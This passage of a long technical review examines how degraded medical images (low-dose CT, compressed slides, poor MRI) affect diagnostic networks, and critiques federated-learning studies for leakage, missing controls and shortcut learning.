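| Touvron and colleagues, photographs at 64 pixels (accuracy) | 77.0% | 29.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 points | 33.8 points |

Mismatch accounts for the larger part of the loss in three of the four rows, but the lung nodule result probably exaggerates it. At 60% of the dose, the clean-trained nodule network was only 63.0% accurate, with an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Yet cutting the dose to 60% raises the noise by a factor of only 1/√0.6, or about 1.3. The clean-trained lymph node network lost almost no sensitivity at half the dose (82.6%) and declined gradually below that. The nodule simulation probably changed more than the noise. Its software projected each scan back into raw data, added noise and reconstructed the image, and the full-dose scans apparently skipped that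 process. If so, much of the 30 points comes from the new reconstruction rather than from the dose. A real change of scanner can also alter the reconstruction, but the experiment does not show how large that effect would be.

For lymph nodes at 5% of the dose, mixed training recovers only 58% of the loss in sensitivity but about 70% of the loss in F1, which also counts false alarms. It found 673 more nodes than the full-dose network and gave 432 more false alarms. The full-dose network's F1 fell from 76.8% at full dose to 68.3% at 5%, and mixed training raised the score at 5% to 74.4%.

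All of these images are simulated, but *Deep learning-based segmentation of ultra-low-dose CT images using an optimized nnU-Net model* also tests networks on outside collections of real low-dose scans. Networks trained on simulated scans at 1% to 10% of the usual tube current outlined organs better on these real scans than networks trained at full dose. The reference outlines for training came from existing full-dose networks rather than from radiologists, so they may contain some of those networks' mistakes. *Improved 3D U-Net robustness against JPEG 2000 compression* likewise reports that a second round of training on compressed pelvic CT scans keeps outlining accurate at high compression.

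Retraining helps much less when the defects in the training images differ from those in the test images. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) added realistic damage to 12 public image collections, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and breast ultrasound. A small network trained without such damage had a mean AUC of 0.841 on the damaged test images. Training on the same kinds of damage raised it by 0.092. Networks trained on every family of defects except the one tested (for example, on noise, compression and colour changes but not on blur, then tested on blur) gained only 0.040, about as much as from generic random changes to colour, contrast and sharpness (0.039).

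An earlier study with everyday images, *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, likewise found that training on one type of noise improved accuracy only on that type, although a single network could learn to handle two. A developer who simulates damage for other sites has to guess what defects their images have, but a site that trains on its own images does not.

Training on degraded images sometimes lowers accuracy on clean ones. In *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018), adding degraded everyday photographs to the training set lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 81% to between 76.2% and 80.5%, depending on the defect. On images with one level of simulated haze, accuracy was 73.7% after training on many levels and 72.3% after training on that level alone. In the lymph node study, the trade-off was milder at full dose,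 where mixed training slightly raised sensitivity but lowered precision from 70.7% to 67.3%.

Real poor images also differ from simulated ones in that their quality can depend on the disease. In diabetic retinopathy, bleeding inside the eye clouds the view, so the sickest eyes often give the worst photographs, as *From discarding to leveraging* points out. Removing poor photographs from the training set would therefore remove many severe cases. But a network that trains on them might learn to treat blur as a sign of severe disease, which would cause false alarms at a clinic where the camera causes the blur.

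### A prostate study with sixteen poor scans

Tang and colleagues studied real differences in quality with 483 prostate MRI cases from 21 centres. Expert radiologists had scored each scan on PI-QUAL, an international quality scale, and 452 cases counted as high quality and 31 as low. Their foundation model, ProFound, had pretrained by filling in hidden parts of scans. They fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on labelled cases, in three versions:

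| Version | High-quality cases | Low-quality cases | Copies in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality only | 180 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Mixed | 180 | 16 | 540 of each quality |
| Low-quality only | 0 | 16 | 1,080 |

The copies were slightly rotated or shifted versions of the same scans. The team tested each version on four tasks. Three used PI-RADS, the score from 1 to 5 that radiologists give for the likelihood of significant cancer. These tasks were to predict the exact score, separate 3 and above from the rest, and separate 4 and above from the rest. The fourth was to separate more aggressive cancers from milder ones by their Gleason score, which pathologists assign from tissue. Test sets had 60 cases, with high-quality to low-quality scan ratios of 14:1, 11:1, 8:1, 5:1 or 2:1. The team drew each test set five times and averaged the results.

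Low-quality scans in training helped on some tasks and hurt on one:

- **Exact PI-RADS score:** accuracy fell as poor scans became more common in the test set, for both the high-quality and mixed versions, but more steeply for the former. The mixed version beat the low-quality one at every ratio.
- **PI-RADS 3 and above:** the high-quality version stayed stable and beat the mixed one in most tests, so the poor scans did harm here.
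- **PI-RADS 4 and above:** the mixed version improved as the share of poor scans rose, and it was significantly better than the high-quality version at 2:1.
- **Gleason score:** the mixed version was fairly stable, while the other two did well only on test sets close to their own training quality. Results varied more than on the other tasks.

Tang and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights to measure what pretraining adds. Averaged over tasks and test ratios, pretraining raised accuracy by 12.55 points when the fine-tuning scans were all high-quality and by 8.34 points when they were mixed, but lowered it by 0.31 points when they were all low-quality.

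Tang and colleagues blame the poor scans, but the small number of patients who supplied them may be another explanation. The low-quality version trained on 16 patients and the high-quality version on 180, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scan quality from that of sample size. Rotating and shifting 16 scans to make 1,080 copies shows the network each patient about 68 times but adds no new anatomy or disease. In the mixed version, the same 16 patients supplied half the training set, each appearing about 34 times, while each high-quality scan appeared three times. The harm on the PI-RADS 3 task could come from the network memorizing those 16 patients rather than from the quality of their scans.

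The test sets also drew on few low-quality scans. Training used 16 of the 31, leaving 15, but a 2:1 test set of 60 needs 20. Either some scans appeared more than once, or training scans were reused in the test, or the real ratio was lower than 2:1. In any case, the five draws must have shared most of their low-quality scans, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty. This matters most for the PI-RADS 4 task, where the mixed version's advantage over the high-quality version was significant only at the 2:1 ratio. No test set consisted only of low-quality scans, so information loss cannot be separated from mismatch loss either.

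The results also don't fully support the conclusion that low-quality training was consistently worse on every task. On the Gleason task, the high-quality version was significantly better than the low-quality one only when high-quality test scans outnumbered low-quality ones by more than ten to one.

A model fine-tuned on 16 high-quality cases, copied to 1,080 in the same way, would help separate the two explanations. If its gain from pretraining also fell to about zero, the shortage of patients would account for most of the result, and training jointly with other hospitals might remedy much of it. If the gain stayed near 12 points, the poor scans would be the more likely cause.

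## Whether federated training raises accuracy at the poor-quality site

Two simulations tested whether a poorly equipped hospital does better by training alone, using a clean site's model or joining a federation. In both, the shared model performed much better than the alternatives. Each simulation used public images, treated one group of them as the hospital's, degraded that group with JPEG compression and trained the shared model with FedAvg.

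### Compressed lymph node slides

The first simulation concerns breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers cut images of 222 microscope slides from two Dutch medical centres into small patches and trained a compact network, MobileNetV2, to detect which patches contained tumour. They simulated three hospitals. C1 and C2 had slides of normal quality. C3 had fewer slides, and the researchers saved its images at a random JPEG quality between 6 and 9, far below the usual 80 or so.

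| Model | AUC on C3's test images |
|---|---|
| Trained at C1 | 0.536 |
| Trained at C2 | 0.667 |
| Trained at C3 | 0.861 |
| Shared model | 0.985 |

The shared model had an AUC of 0.976 at C1 and 0.980 at C2, so it performed about as well on the heavily compressed images as on the clean ones. Information loss was therefore close to zero, and the gain came entirely from reducing mismatch and scarcity loss.

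C3 trained its own model on images compressed like the test images, so that model's shortfall of 0.124 (0.985 − 0.861) is scarcity loss. Most of the borrowed models' shortfall is mismatch loss. C1's model had an AUC of 0.921 on C2's clean slides but 0.536 on C3's, a mismatch loss of 0.385. The remaining 0.064 of its shortfall is scarcity loss, because C1 also had too few slides. C2's model had a mismatch loss of 0.263 and a scarcity loss of 0.055.

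Surprisingly, such heavy compression destroyed no useful information, even though the mammogram network in the last section permanently lost 0.09 at extreme compression. This is probably because the network here only had to decide whether a patch contained tumour, and colour and coarse texture may be enough for that. The result might have been different if it had been searching for single stray cancer cells.

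All three sites used slides from the same two centres, with colours standardized by software, so the sites differed in little except compression and size. This leaves few confounders in the comparison, but it also makes federated averaging easier than it would be between real hospitals. With 222 slides split among three sites, each test set has at most a few dozen slides, so differences of 0.01 mean little.

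FedAvg gave C3 the smallest weight because it had the fewest images, but the shared model still learned to read them. Correcting the mismatch may not require many degraded images, at least when they all have the same defect.

### Compressed retinal photographs

Mohan Raj and colleagues ran the second simulation, on diabetic retinopathy. Their three sites were the public retinal photograph collections DDR from China (12,256 images), EyePACS from California (11,673) and APTOS from India (3,357). They compressed the APTOS photographs to a JPEG quality between 30 and 50. The network, EfficientNetB0, sorted each photograph into one of five grades, from no disease to the most severe form. On the APTOS test photographs, the DDR model was 55.3% accurate, the EyePACS model 63.9% and the shared model 91.1%.

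A review, *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), cites this as evidence about image quality, crediting the system with "resilience to lower-quality images". But the poor-quality site also differs from the others in country and camera, and no run used the uncompressed APTOS photographs, so it is unknown how much of the borrowed models' failure was due to compression.

The degradation may have had very little effect. In *FedDAG* (2025), a FedAvg model trained on other retinal collections was 59.5% accurate on APTOS photographs that had not been deliberately degraded. That is midway between the two borrowed models' scores, but the network and training images were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. JPEG quality of 30 to 50 is also fairly mild, well above the level at which the prostate slide network began to fail.

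The shared model probably corrected a mismatch that came mainly from a new country and new cameras. The clinic's patients would benefit whatever the cause, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether federated training makes up for poor images.

### Scores that look too high

The shared model was also 97.1% accurate on the DDR test photographs and 96.3% on those from EyePACS. These figures are hard to believe. Before the federated experiment, Mohan Raj and colleagues had tested the same network on DDR alone with five-fold cross-validation, and its accuracy was 79.0%.

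Adding American and Indian photographs is unlikely to raise accuracy on DDR by 18 points. *AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis Enhancement through Image Processing* (2025) left out DDR's unreadable photographs and reports 81% to 82% for three single networks and 84.4% for the three combined. In *HierarchiRetina*, Uddin, Farhan and colleagues (2026) developed their network on 51,445 photographs from six collections, far more than the simulated federation had. They reached 85.6% on DDR's official test images, and the best earlier result they found was 83.8%. They counted unreadable photographs as a sixth class, but their network recognised those almost perfectly, so the extra class can't explain why their accuracy was lower than the simulated federation's.

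The simulation's results are also inconsistent. Before training, Mohan Raj and colleagues set aside 6,500 photographs, half from DDR and half from EyePACS, as an independent test. The shared model was 93.2% accurate on these, but it averaged 96.7% on the two sites' own test sets, about 1,700 photographs from the same collections. The gap is more than six times its standard error, so it is not due to chance.

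The DDR model's 88.8% accuracy on the independent test is even stranger. If it was still 79.0% accurate on the DDR half, it must have been 98.5% accurate on the American half, even though it was trained on no American images.

Augmentation could explain part of this. The severe grades are rare, so the team added flipped, rotated, brightened or blurred copies of photographs. If they made the copies before splitting the data, versions of one photograph could land in both the training and the test set, a leak that *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) describes. The network would then recognise some test photographs from memory. The team's paper describes the split before the augmentation, but it also mentions balancing the three datasets without limiting this to their training parts, so the actual order is uncertain.

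Two other cases give an idea of how large the effect can be:

- *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* describes a breast cancer model whose developers tripled the positive patches by rotation before splitting. F1 was 86.4% on the resulting test set and 77.1% on patches from 30 patients whom they had set aside first. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, barely changed (85.3% and 84.6%), so the size of the effect depends on the measure.
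- Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, compare published results on one Bangladeshi collection of retinal photographs. A team that augmented first reported 96.1% accuracy, and a team that split first reported 86.1%. The second team used only about a third of the photographs, so the order of the steps may not account for the whole gap.

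Copies made after the independent photographs were removed from the pool would inflate the two sites' test scores but not the independent score. That is consistent with the 96.7% and 93.2%, but it would not explain why the independent score is so far above 79.0%.

A second leak might add to it. EyePACS has a left-eye and a right-eye photograph for each patient, so a split by photograph can put one eye in the training set and the other in the test set. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) examines this problem and cites a study of brain scans in which splitting by slice instead of by patient inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%. But this leak would mainly raise scores on the EyePACS photographs, and the high scores on DDR remain unexplained.

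Leakage matters for the claim about the poor-quality site because leaked copies could raise the shared model's score on the APTOS test but not the scores of the DDR and EyePACS models. Of the three, only the shared model had trained on any version of an APTOS photograph.

*Enhancing Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Accuracy through Dual Attention Mechanism in Deep Learning* (2025) provides a rough check. It trained the same type of network on APTOS alone and reached 82% accuracy on validation photographs. If the shared model's true accuracy at the Indian site is also about 82%, it still beats the better borrowed model by 18 points, but it may be no better than a model the clinic could train by itself on its roughly 3,000 photographs.

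### Four missing controls

Both simulations compare the shared model with each site's local model and with borrowed models used unchanged. Four more runs, each tested on the poor-quality site's images, would show where the gain comes from.

| Missing control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Pooled training on all sites' images | How much accuracy is lost by averaging parameters |
| A federation of the clean sites only | Whether the poor-quality site's own images are needed, or just more clean ones |
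| An outside model fine-tuned at the site | Whether the site needs to join a federation at all |
| Clean sites that also train on degraded copies | Whether simulated damage can replace the site's own images |

*Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) trained networks to judge from dental X-rays how close a wisdom tooth lies to the canal that carries the nerve of the lower jaw. On a common test set, the eight local models had a mean AUC of 0.672, the federated model reached 0.757, and a model trained on pooled data reached 0.831. The comparison with pooled training shows that the federated model achieved only about half of the possible gain. For the retinal simulation, a pooled run would also check the test images. If a pooled model also scored 97% on DDR, the fault would lie in the test set and not in the federated training.

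In the lymph node simulation, C1 and C2 could have trained a joint model without C3, the poor-quality site, and then given it to C3. More clean slides would reduce their scarcity loss of about 0.06, but probably not the much larger mismatch loss. If the joint model still failed at C3, that would confirm that the shared model needed C3's own slides.

Rubak, Naveed and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation*, did include this control, along with local and pooled training. They set aside a tenth of 2,066 dental X-rays for testing, divided the rest at random among five simulated sites, and added strong noise (a standard deviation of 25 grey levels) to one site's images. They then trained networks to outline teeth. The noisy site's own model had a median Dice score of 0.932, and the shared model had 0.949. However, every test image was clean,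 so the result shows how the models would perform if the site began producing clean images. It doesn't show how well either model reads the site's current noisy X-rays.

**Fine-tuning an outside model.** This is the most important of the four because it is the alternative to joining that takes the fewest resources. Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, tested it with real images. They trained a network on a large Spanish collection to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound picture shows, such as the head or the thigh bone. Then they retrained its last four layers with a few pictures from each of five African centres, some of which had cheaper machines. For comparison, they trained networks without the Spanish images.

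| Centre | Best AUC without Spanish images | AUC after fine-tuning the Spanish model |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| Egypt | 90.8% | 98.8% |
| Algeria | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| Uganda | 99.5% | 100% |
| Ghana | 97.6% | 98.6% |

Four to six patients from a centre were enough to reach the highest AUC. In Algeria, where the imaging protocol was similar to the European one, the Spanish model reached 97.9% without adaptation. Training on Spanish and African images together also worked, but the result depended heavily on how many Spanish images the team included, and each pass through the data took eight times as long.

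Recognising a body part is much easier than diagnosing a disease, and each centre supplied only 25 patients, half of them for testing. Fine-tuning the last layers may also be too little when the damage is severe, as it was for the 64-pixel photographs in the last section. A site with heavily compressed slides might have to retrain the whole network, or at least replace the stored averages in its normalization layers. But if either worked at C3, a hospital with clean images could share its model once, and C3 would get most of the benefit without a federation.

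**Degraded copies at the clean sites.** This control would be easy to run in both simulations, because the clean sites could apply exactly the same JPEG settings to copies of their own images. If models trained on those copies matched the shared model, the gain would have come from seeing compressed images, which federated training is only one way to provide. The image damage at real hospitals is harder to imitate, and in the MedMNIST-C experiments, training on the wrong kinds of damage helped less than half as much as training on the right kind.

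### Federations with real hospitals' images

Simulated compression poorly reproduces the effects of an ageing scanner, so results from real hospitals are stronger evidence. Apart from the African tuberculosis federation, which included poor-quality films from Uganda, few recent projects report both accuracy and any information about image quality for each site.

The closest study is *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation* (Skorupko, Avgoustidis and colleagues, 2025). One of its tasks was to outline the fetal abdomen in ultrasound images from Algeria, Egypt, Malawi and Spain. The Spanish images averaged 1,228 × 1,276 pixels, roughly 2.5 to 3 times as many along each side as the African ones. In the version shown here, the sites first shared summaries of their image sizes so they could all use the same network design, then trained with FedAvg. The scores are Dice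 scores averaged over five data splits.

| Site | Average image size (pixels) | Studies | Local model | Shared model | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 418 × 500 | 25 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Egypt | 450 × 400 | 20 | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Malawi | 400 × 500 | 25 | 0.926 | 0.946 | 0.943 |

The shared model did as well as pooled training at all three African sites, and better than the local models in Egypt and Malawi. The outlines there also became more accurate, with the distance that covers 95% of boundary errors falling from 24 to 15 pixels in Egypt and from 27 to 14 in Malawi.

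Algeria gained almost nothing, although its images were as coarse as the other sites' and it had no more of them than Malawi, so low resolution alone apparently does not predict how much a site gains. The gains are modest, and the Egyptian local model's score varied by 0.037 between the five splits. The data came from real hospitals, but the final training ran on a single computer cluster, and the study included no fine-tuned outside model for comparison.

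Skorupko and colleagues also tested the shared model on 178 studies from Sierra Leone, which had taken no part in training and whose images were sharper than those from the other African sites. The Dice score was 0.808, or 0.850 when each site kept its own network design and shared only the compatible layers. Both are well below the 0.94 to 0.95 at the participating African sites. This might mean that a site has to take part, or adapt the model, to get the full benefit, though differences in how people drew the reference outlines could also explain the gap.

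Having few images can by itself explain a large gain from federated training at a small site, so such a gain is not evidence that federated training compensates for poor images. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* measured angles of the lower spine on X-rays from several hospitals. At a hospital with few images, the mean error for the tilt of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, fell from 16.5° with the hospital's own model to 6.9° with the shared one, and pooled training gave 7.0°. At a hospital with many images, the error hardly changed, from 5.9° to 5.1°.

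Other federations have too little data from the site of interest, or no measure of image quality. In *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (2025), on an inherited muscle disease, the smaller of two institutions had fewer misclassifications after federation, but its test set contained only four images. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) reports mean Dice gains of only 0.003 to 0.007 over two centres' local models and does not compare the centres' scan quality.

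Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, used federated training on brain scans from three institutions. The shared model's Dice scores were 0.80, 0.71 and 0.66, with the lowest at the smallest site, which had 28 training cases and 10 test cases. The team measured the signal-to-noise ratio of every scan as a quality check but did not publish the results by site, so readers can't tell whether noisier scans contributed to the low score.

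Only one site had a locally trained model, which achieved a higher Dice score there than the shared model (0.88 against 0.80). The shared model found more of the lesions (89% against 85%) but raised more false alarms. That site had 105 training cases, so the result is weak evidence about the site with 28.

Hindawi and colleagues explain that real federations lack such comparisons because not every hospital has the expertise to train a local model, and privacy rules prevented pooled training. The rules are less of an obstacle to the other missing controls, because a federation of the clean sites, a fine-tuned outside model and degraded copies all leave every patient's images where they are. A coordinating team could supply the expertise by sending each site the training program, as it already does for the shared model.

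## Whether a poor-quality site's data help or harm the shared model

The African tuberculosis federation included a site in Uganda with poor-quality images. Its researchers concluded that the Ugandan films did no significant harm to the shared model.

### Uganda in the tuberculosis federation

Fabila and colleagues gathered 3,380 chest X-rays for centres in eight countries. Nigeria supplied 1,726, just over half, and Uganda 507, or 15%. The centres in Ghana and The Gambia had no films ready for training, so each used 250 from a public collection. Every site first trained a local model with 100 passes through its own images. The sites then trained the shared model together over 20 rounds, each making ten passes through its images per round.

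The shared model beat the local models on balanced accuracy, and the team wrote that the Ugandan films had contributed "without significantly degrading model performance". But they never trained a shared model without Uganda's films, so the effect of those films is unknown. Beating the local models is weak evidence, because nearly all of them gave every patient the same answer, which yields a balanced accuracy of 50%. Only the Nigerian model was useful, with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity on its own films, but these fell to 67% and 26% on Mozambique's.

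Uganda may also have had too little influence to do much damage. If the server weighted the sites by their number of images, as FedAvg does, Nigeria would have contributed about 86% of the change in each round and Uganda about 7%, by the same rough calculation as in the site C example.

The Ugandan local model classified every patient as positive. Poor image quality is not necessarily the reason, because the Ethiopian model did the same and the team did not single out Ethiopia's films as poor. The team attributes both results to the fact that most of the films in each country came from patients with tuberculosis. That cannot be the full explanation, since 78% of the Congolese films were positive and that model apparently classified everyone as healthy. Some of these models may not have learned the task because they had so few images.

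Poor films from mostly sick patients could still harm the shared model. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the Ugandan films and 40% of the others show tuberculosis. When the lungs are ambiguous, a network can reduce its training loss by predicting tuberculosis whenever the film is noisy, which is right four times in five. Healthy Ugandans would then get false alarms, as would healthy people elsewhere whose films were noisy. The experiment could hardly have detected this, because the team kept a tenth of each site's films for testing, which is about 50 from Uganda, and only a minority of those came from healthy patients.

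### One flawed site among 71

A much larger federation had a similar problem. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a network to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. After training, they looked for sites where the shared model scored unusually low and found Site 48, which had 46 patients. The tumour outlines that Site 48 had supplied as the correct answers were faulty, and the paper does not report any problem with the scans.

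The shared model's average score across the federation kept rising during training, and the team took this as a sign that federated learning is robust to data quality problems. They suspect that Site 48, with 0.7% of the patients, was too small to matter. They also say it "remains unknown" how much better the model would have been if they had excluded or corrected the faulty data.

Two details make the evidence for robustness weaker than it looks. The team found and corrected other faults during training, but only those large enough to affect the score for the whole federation, so the faults that remained were the ones least likely to show up in that score. The federation also had enough data that adding more of any kind made little difference. On patients from sites outside the training, a preliminary model trained on 2,471 patients did about as well as the final model, which was trained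 on 3,800 more, so 46 patients with bad data could hardly have changed the result.

### A toy model of when extra data help

Neither federation compared training with and without its flawed site, but a simple calculation shows when imperfect data should help. Suppose the sites want to estimate one number, such as the average brightness of healthy lung. The clean sites have *m* measurements, scattered around the true value with standard deviation *s*. The poor-quality site has *n* measurements with the same scatter, but its machine adds a fixed bias *b* to each one. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) analyses hospitals that average their estimates in much this way, and *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies the case with two sources.

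The average of the clean measurements alone has an expected squared error of *s*²/*m*. Pooling all *m* + *n* measurements reduces the random part of the error to *s*²/(*m* + *n*), but it also shifts the average by *nb*/(*m* + *n*). The expected squared error is the random part plus the square of the shift, so pooling helps patients at the clean sites only if

$$\frac{s^2}{m+n} + \left(\frac{nb}{m+n}\right)^2 < \frac{s^2}{m}$$

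Moving the first term to the right leaves *s*²*n*/(*m*(*m* + *n*)) there. Multiplying both sides by (*m* + *n*)²/*n*² then gives

$$b^2 < s^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The right-hand side is also the variance of the difference between the clean average and the degraded one. Simple pooling therefore helps clean patients only when the bias is smaller than the standard error of its estimate from the same data. If the sites can clearly see that the poor machine reads too high, pooling by size already reduces accuracy for clean patients.

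With 1,000 clean measurements and 50 degraded ones, pooling helps if the bias is below 0.145*s*. Take a bias of 0.3*s*, about twice that limit. Averaging by size, as FedAvg does, gives the degraded data 50/1,050 of the weight, or 4.8%. The weight that minimises the error for clean patients is much smaller:

$$w = \frac{s^2/m}{s^2/m + s^2/n + b^2} = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.02 + 0.09} = 0.9\%$$

The opposite holds for the poor site's own patients. Their images come from the biased machine, so the shifted value is the useful one for them, and the clean measurements are off by *b*. The best weight for the degraded data is then (0.001 + 0.09)/0.111, or 82%.

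| Weight of the degraded data | Squared error, clean sites' patients | Squared error, poor site's patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean data only) | 1.00 | 91.0 |
| 0.9% (best for clean patients) | 0.99 | 89.4 |
| 4.8% (averaging by size) | 1.16 | 82.6 |
| 82% (best for the poor site) | 74.0 | 16.4 |
| 100% (degraded data only) | 110.0 | 20.0 |

The errors are in thousandths of *s*². No single weight suits both groups of patients. Weighting sites by size raises the error for clean patients by 16% and gives the poor site's patients four times the error of an estimate from their own 50 measurements. Even at the best weight for clean patients, the degraded data improve their estimate by less than 1%.

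A clean site with 14 measurements or fewer would still gain from pooling at this bias, because its own estimate is so unreliable. As its own data grow, the best weight for the outside data falls towards zero. Even without bias, random noise can make weighting sites by size harmful to the clean site's patients. This happens once the poor site's measurements scatter more than about 1.4 times as widely as the clean site's.

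In Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, hospitals differ from each other at random, and none is singled out as having poor-quality data. When three hospitals have 5, 5 and 25 patients, pooling lowers the error of the two small ones from 2 to 1.55 and raises that of the large one from 0.40 to 0.41. The large hospital would therefore rather stay out, and the two small ones do best by pooling only with each other, which gives an error of 1.5. When all three have 5 patients, pooling lowers everyone's error from 2 to 1.3, but when all three have 25, it raises everyone's error from 0.4 to 0.8. If each hospital could choose its own best weights for every partner's estimate, which FedAvg does not allow, the full federation would always give every hospital its lowest error.

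### Where real networks depart from the toy model

The toy model uses one number for every patient, while a network has millions of parameters and can treat blurred and sharp images differently. In the simulation with compressed lymph node slides, one shared model performed about as well on the degraded slides as on the clean ones. A toy model with a large bias could not do that well on both groups at once.

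*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a result for classifiers that resembles the toy model's. Once a site has enough labelled examples of its own, it does not need outside data, and using them lowers accuracy. The number required rises with the flexibility of the model and falls as the site's own data and the outside data become less alike. Because the result comes from an upper limit on the error, it is a better guide to this general pattern than to the exact number of images needed. By this measure, few hospitals are likely to have enough images for a modern network.

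Training on degraded images can improve a network's results on good ones, because the network can still learn shapes and textures that both kinds share. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) tests this. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on part of a set of photographs at the full 32 × 32 pixels, then added the rest of the set at 8 × 8. Adding the coarse images improved results on full-resolution photographs across several datasets and network designs. The experiments also include data from several centres whose images naturally differed, with testing on one centre's high-resolution images.

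This is the strongest argument for keeping a coarse site in the federation, but it depends on the study's conditions. The study focuses on settings where good images are scarce, which is also where the toy model predicts a gain. Its networks process the coarse images at their original low resolution, whereas hospital software usually enlarges them to the common input size. Coarse sampling was also the only defect the researchers deliberately introduced.

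The flexibility that lets a network treat two kinds of image differently also has a drawback, because the network can learn to recognise which hospital an image came from and then use what it has learned about how common the disease is there.

### When an added hospital lowers accuracy

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public chest X-ray collections to measure how often adding a second collection to the training data harms a model. They trained DenseNet-121 to detect each of nine labels, first on one collection and then on that collection plus a second. They split the test patients from both collections into four groups, those with and without the label in each collection, and reported accuracy for the group on which the model did worst.

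Adding the second hospital's images lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included that hospital. Part of the benefit in the other comparisons came from having more images. When the team cut the combined set to the size of the original one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of the comparisons.

Their explanation is a shortcut, a clue that predicts the diagnosis in the training images but has nothing to do with the disease. Pneumonia appears on 6.8% of the films in one collection and 1.3% in another, so if a network trains on both, identifying a film's source helps it predict the diagnosis. A network trained to recognise the source picked the correct one of the four collections 73% of the time from a patch of just 8 × 8 pixels, where guessing would give 25%.

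The pattern of errors fits this explanation. A shortcut should help patients whose diagnosis is typical of their hospital, such as sick patients where the disease is common, and hurt the rest. This happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons that showed a loss. However, adding a second hospital's data almost always helped the network detect enlarged hearts, which are fairly easy to see, but often hurt detection of pneumonia, which is harder.

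Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from one hospital until the disease was equally common at both. This improved 45 of the 47 losing comparisons, but in 12 of those 45 the network still did no better than one trained on a single hospital.

Some losses may come from the cut-off used to measure accuracy rather than from a shortcut. Adding a hospital where the disease is rare makes a network less likely to classify any patient as sick. This alone would lower accuracy for sick patients, and a new cut-off could undo it. An average over all patients can also hide the losses. Compton and colleagues cite an earlier chest X-ray study in which training on data from two hospitals raised both average accuracy and AUC on a mixed test set.

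Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found gains and losses of the same kind outside imaging. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. For one hospital, a simple statistical model had an AUC of 0.842 when it trained on that hospital's patients alone. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. (The paper's sentence calls both groups "the worst three", but the rest of the text makes clear that the first group is the best three.)

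To measure similarity, the team trained a small program to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more easily it could do so, the worse a model from one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was weak (−0.30), but stronger than for any comparison of the patients' age, sex or race. The AUC differences are small for test sets of 400 patients, perhaps 20 to 40 of whom died.

The type of model mattered too. At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even when trained with the three least similar partners. This may be because a network can adapt to each source, whereas all sites in the toy model share one number.

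### Poor images or a recognisable source

An added source can do harm even without poor image quality, since none of these experiments had a site with especially poor images. A study of screening mammograms comes closer to testing poor quality, because one of its sources was old film. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 exams from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, 149 of them suspicious. They took a large network already trained on mammograms, left it unchanged, and trained only a final layer to separate normal from suspicious exams. Then they added abnormal cases from two outside collections and tested every version on the same Canadian exams.

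| Training images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exams only | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| Plus abnormal digital mammograms from China | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
| Plus abnormal scanned films | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| Plus both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

The scanned films lowered the AUC by 0.097 and the modern digital images by 0.093. These losses are practically equal, so the grain and scanning marks of old film were probably not the main problem.

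The researchers attribute this to a shortcut. Every normal exam in training came from Canada, so the model could label an image abnormal if it looked like it came from another country. When they trained the same kind of final layer to identify each image's source, its AUC was 0.9998.

However, another of their results doesn't fit this explanation. They also tested the models on mixed sets in which every outside case was abnormal. A network that had learned to treat foreign-looking images as abnormal should have scored almost perfectly on those cases, but the AUC was only about 0.65. So the final layer can't have relied much on the images' source, even though that information was available to it.

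Dilution may be a better explanation. The training program put 20 abnormal images into every batch of 80. Each outside collection has about eleven times as many cases as the 149 suspicious Canadian exams. If the team used all of them, most of the abnormal images in a batch were clear-cut lesions from elsewhere, and the network got little training on the subtle changes that screening has to catch. The test set was also small, with about 30 suspicious exams. The team found all three losses statistically significant, but notes that its test was somewhat too optimistic because it treated the four views in each exam as independent.

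A source can therefore do harm even when its images are good. For a poor-quality site, it helps to separate three possible causes of harm:

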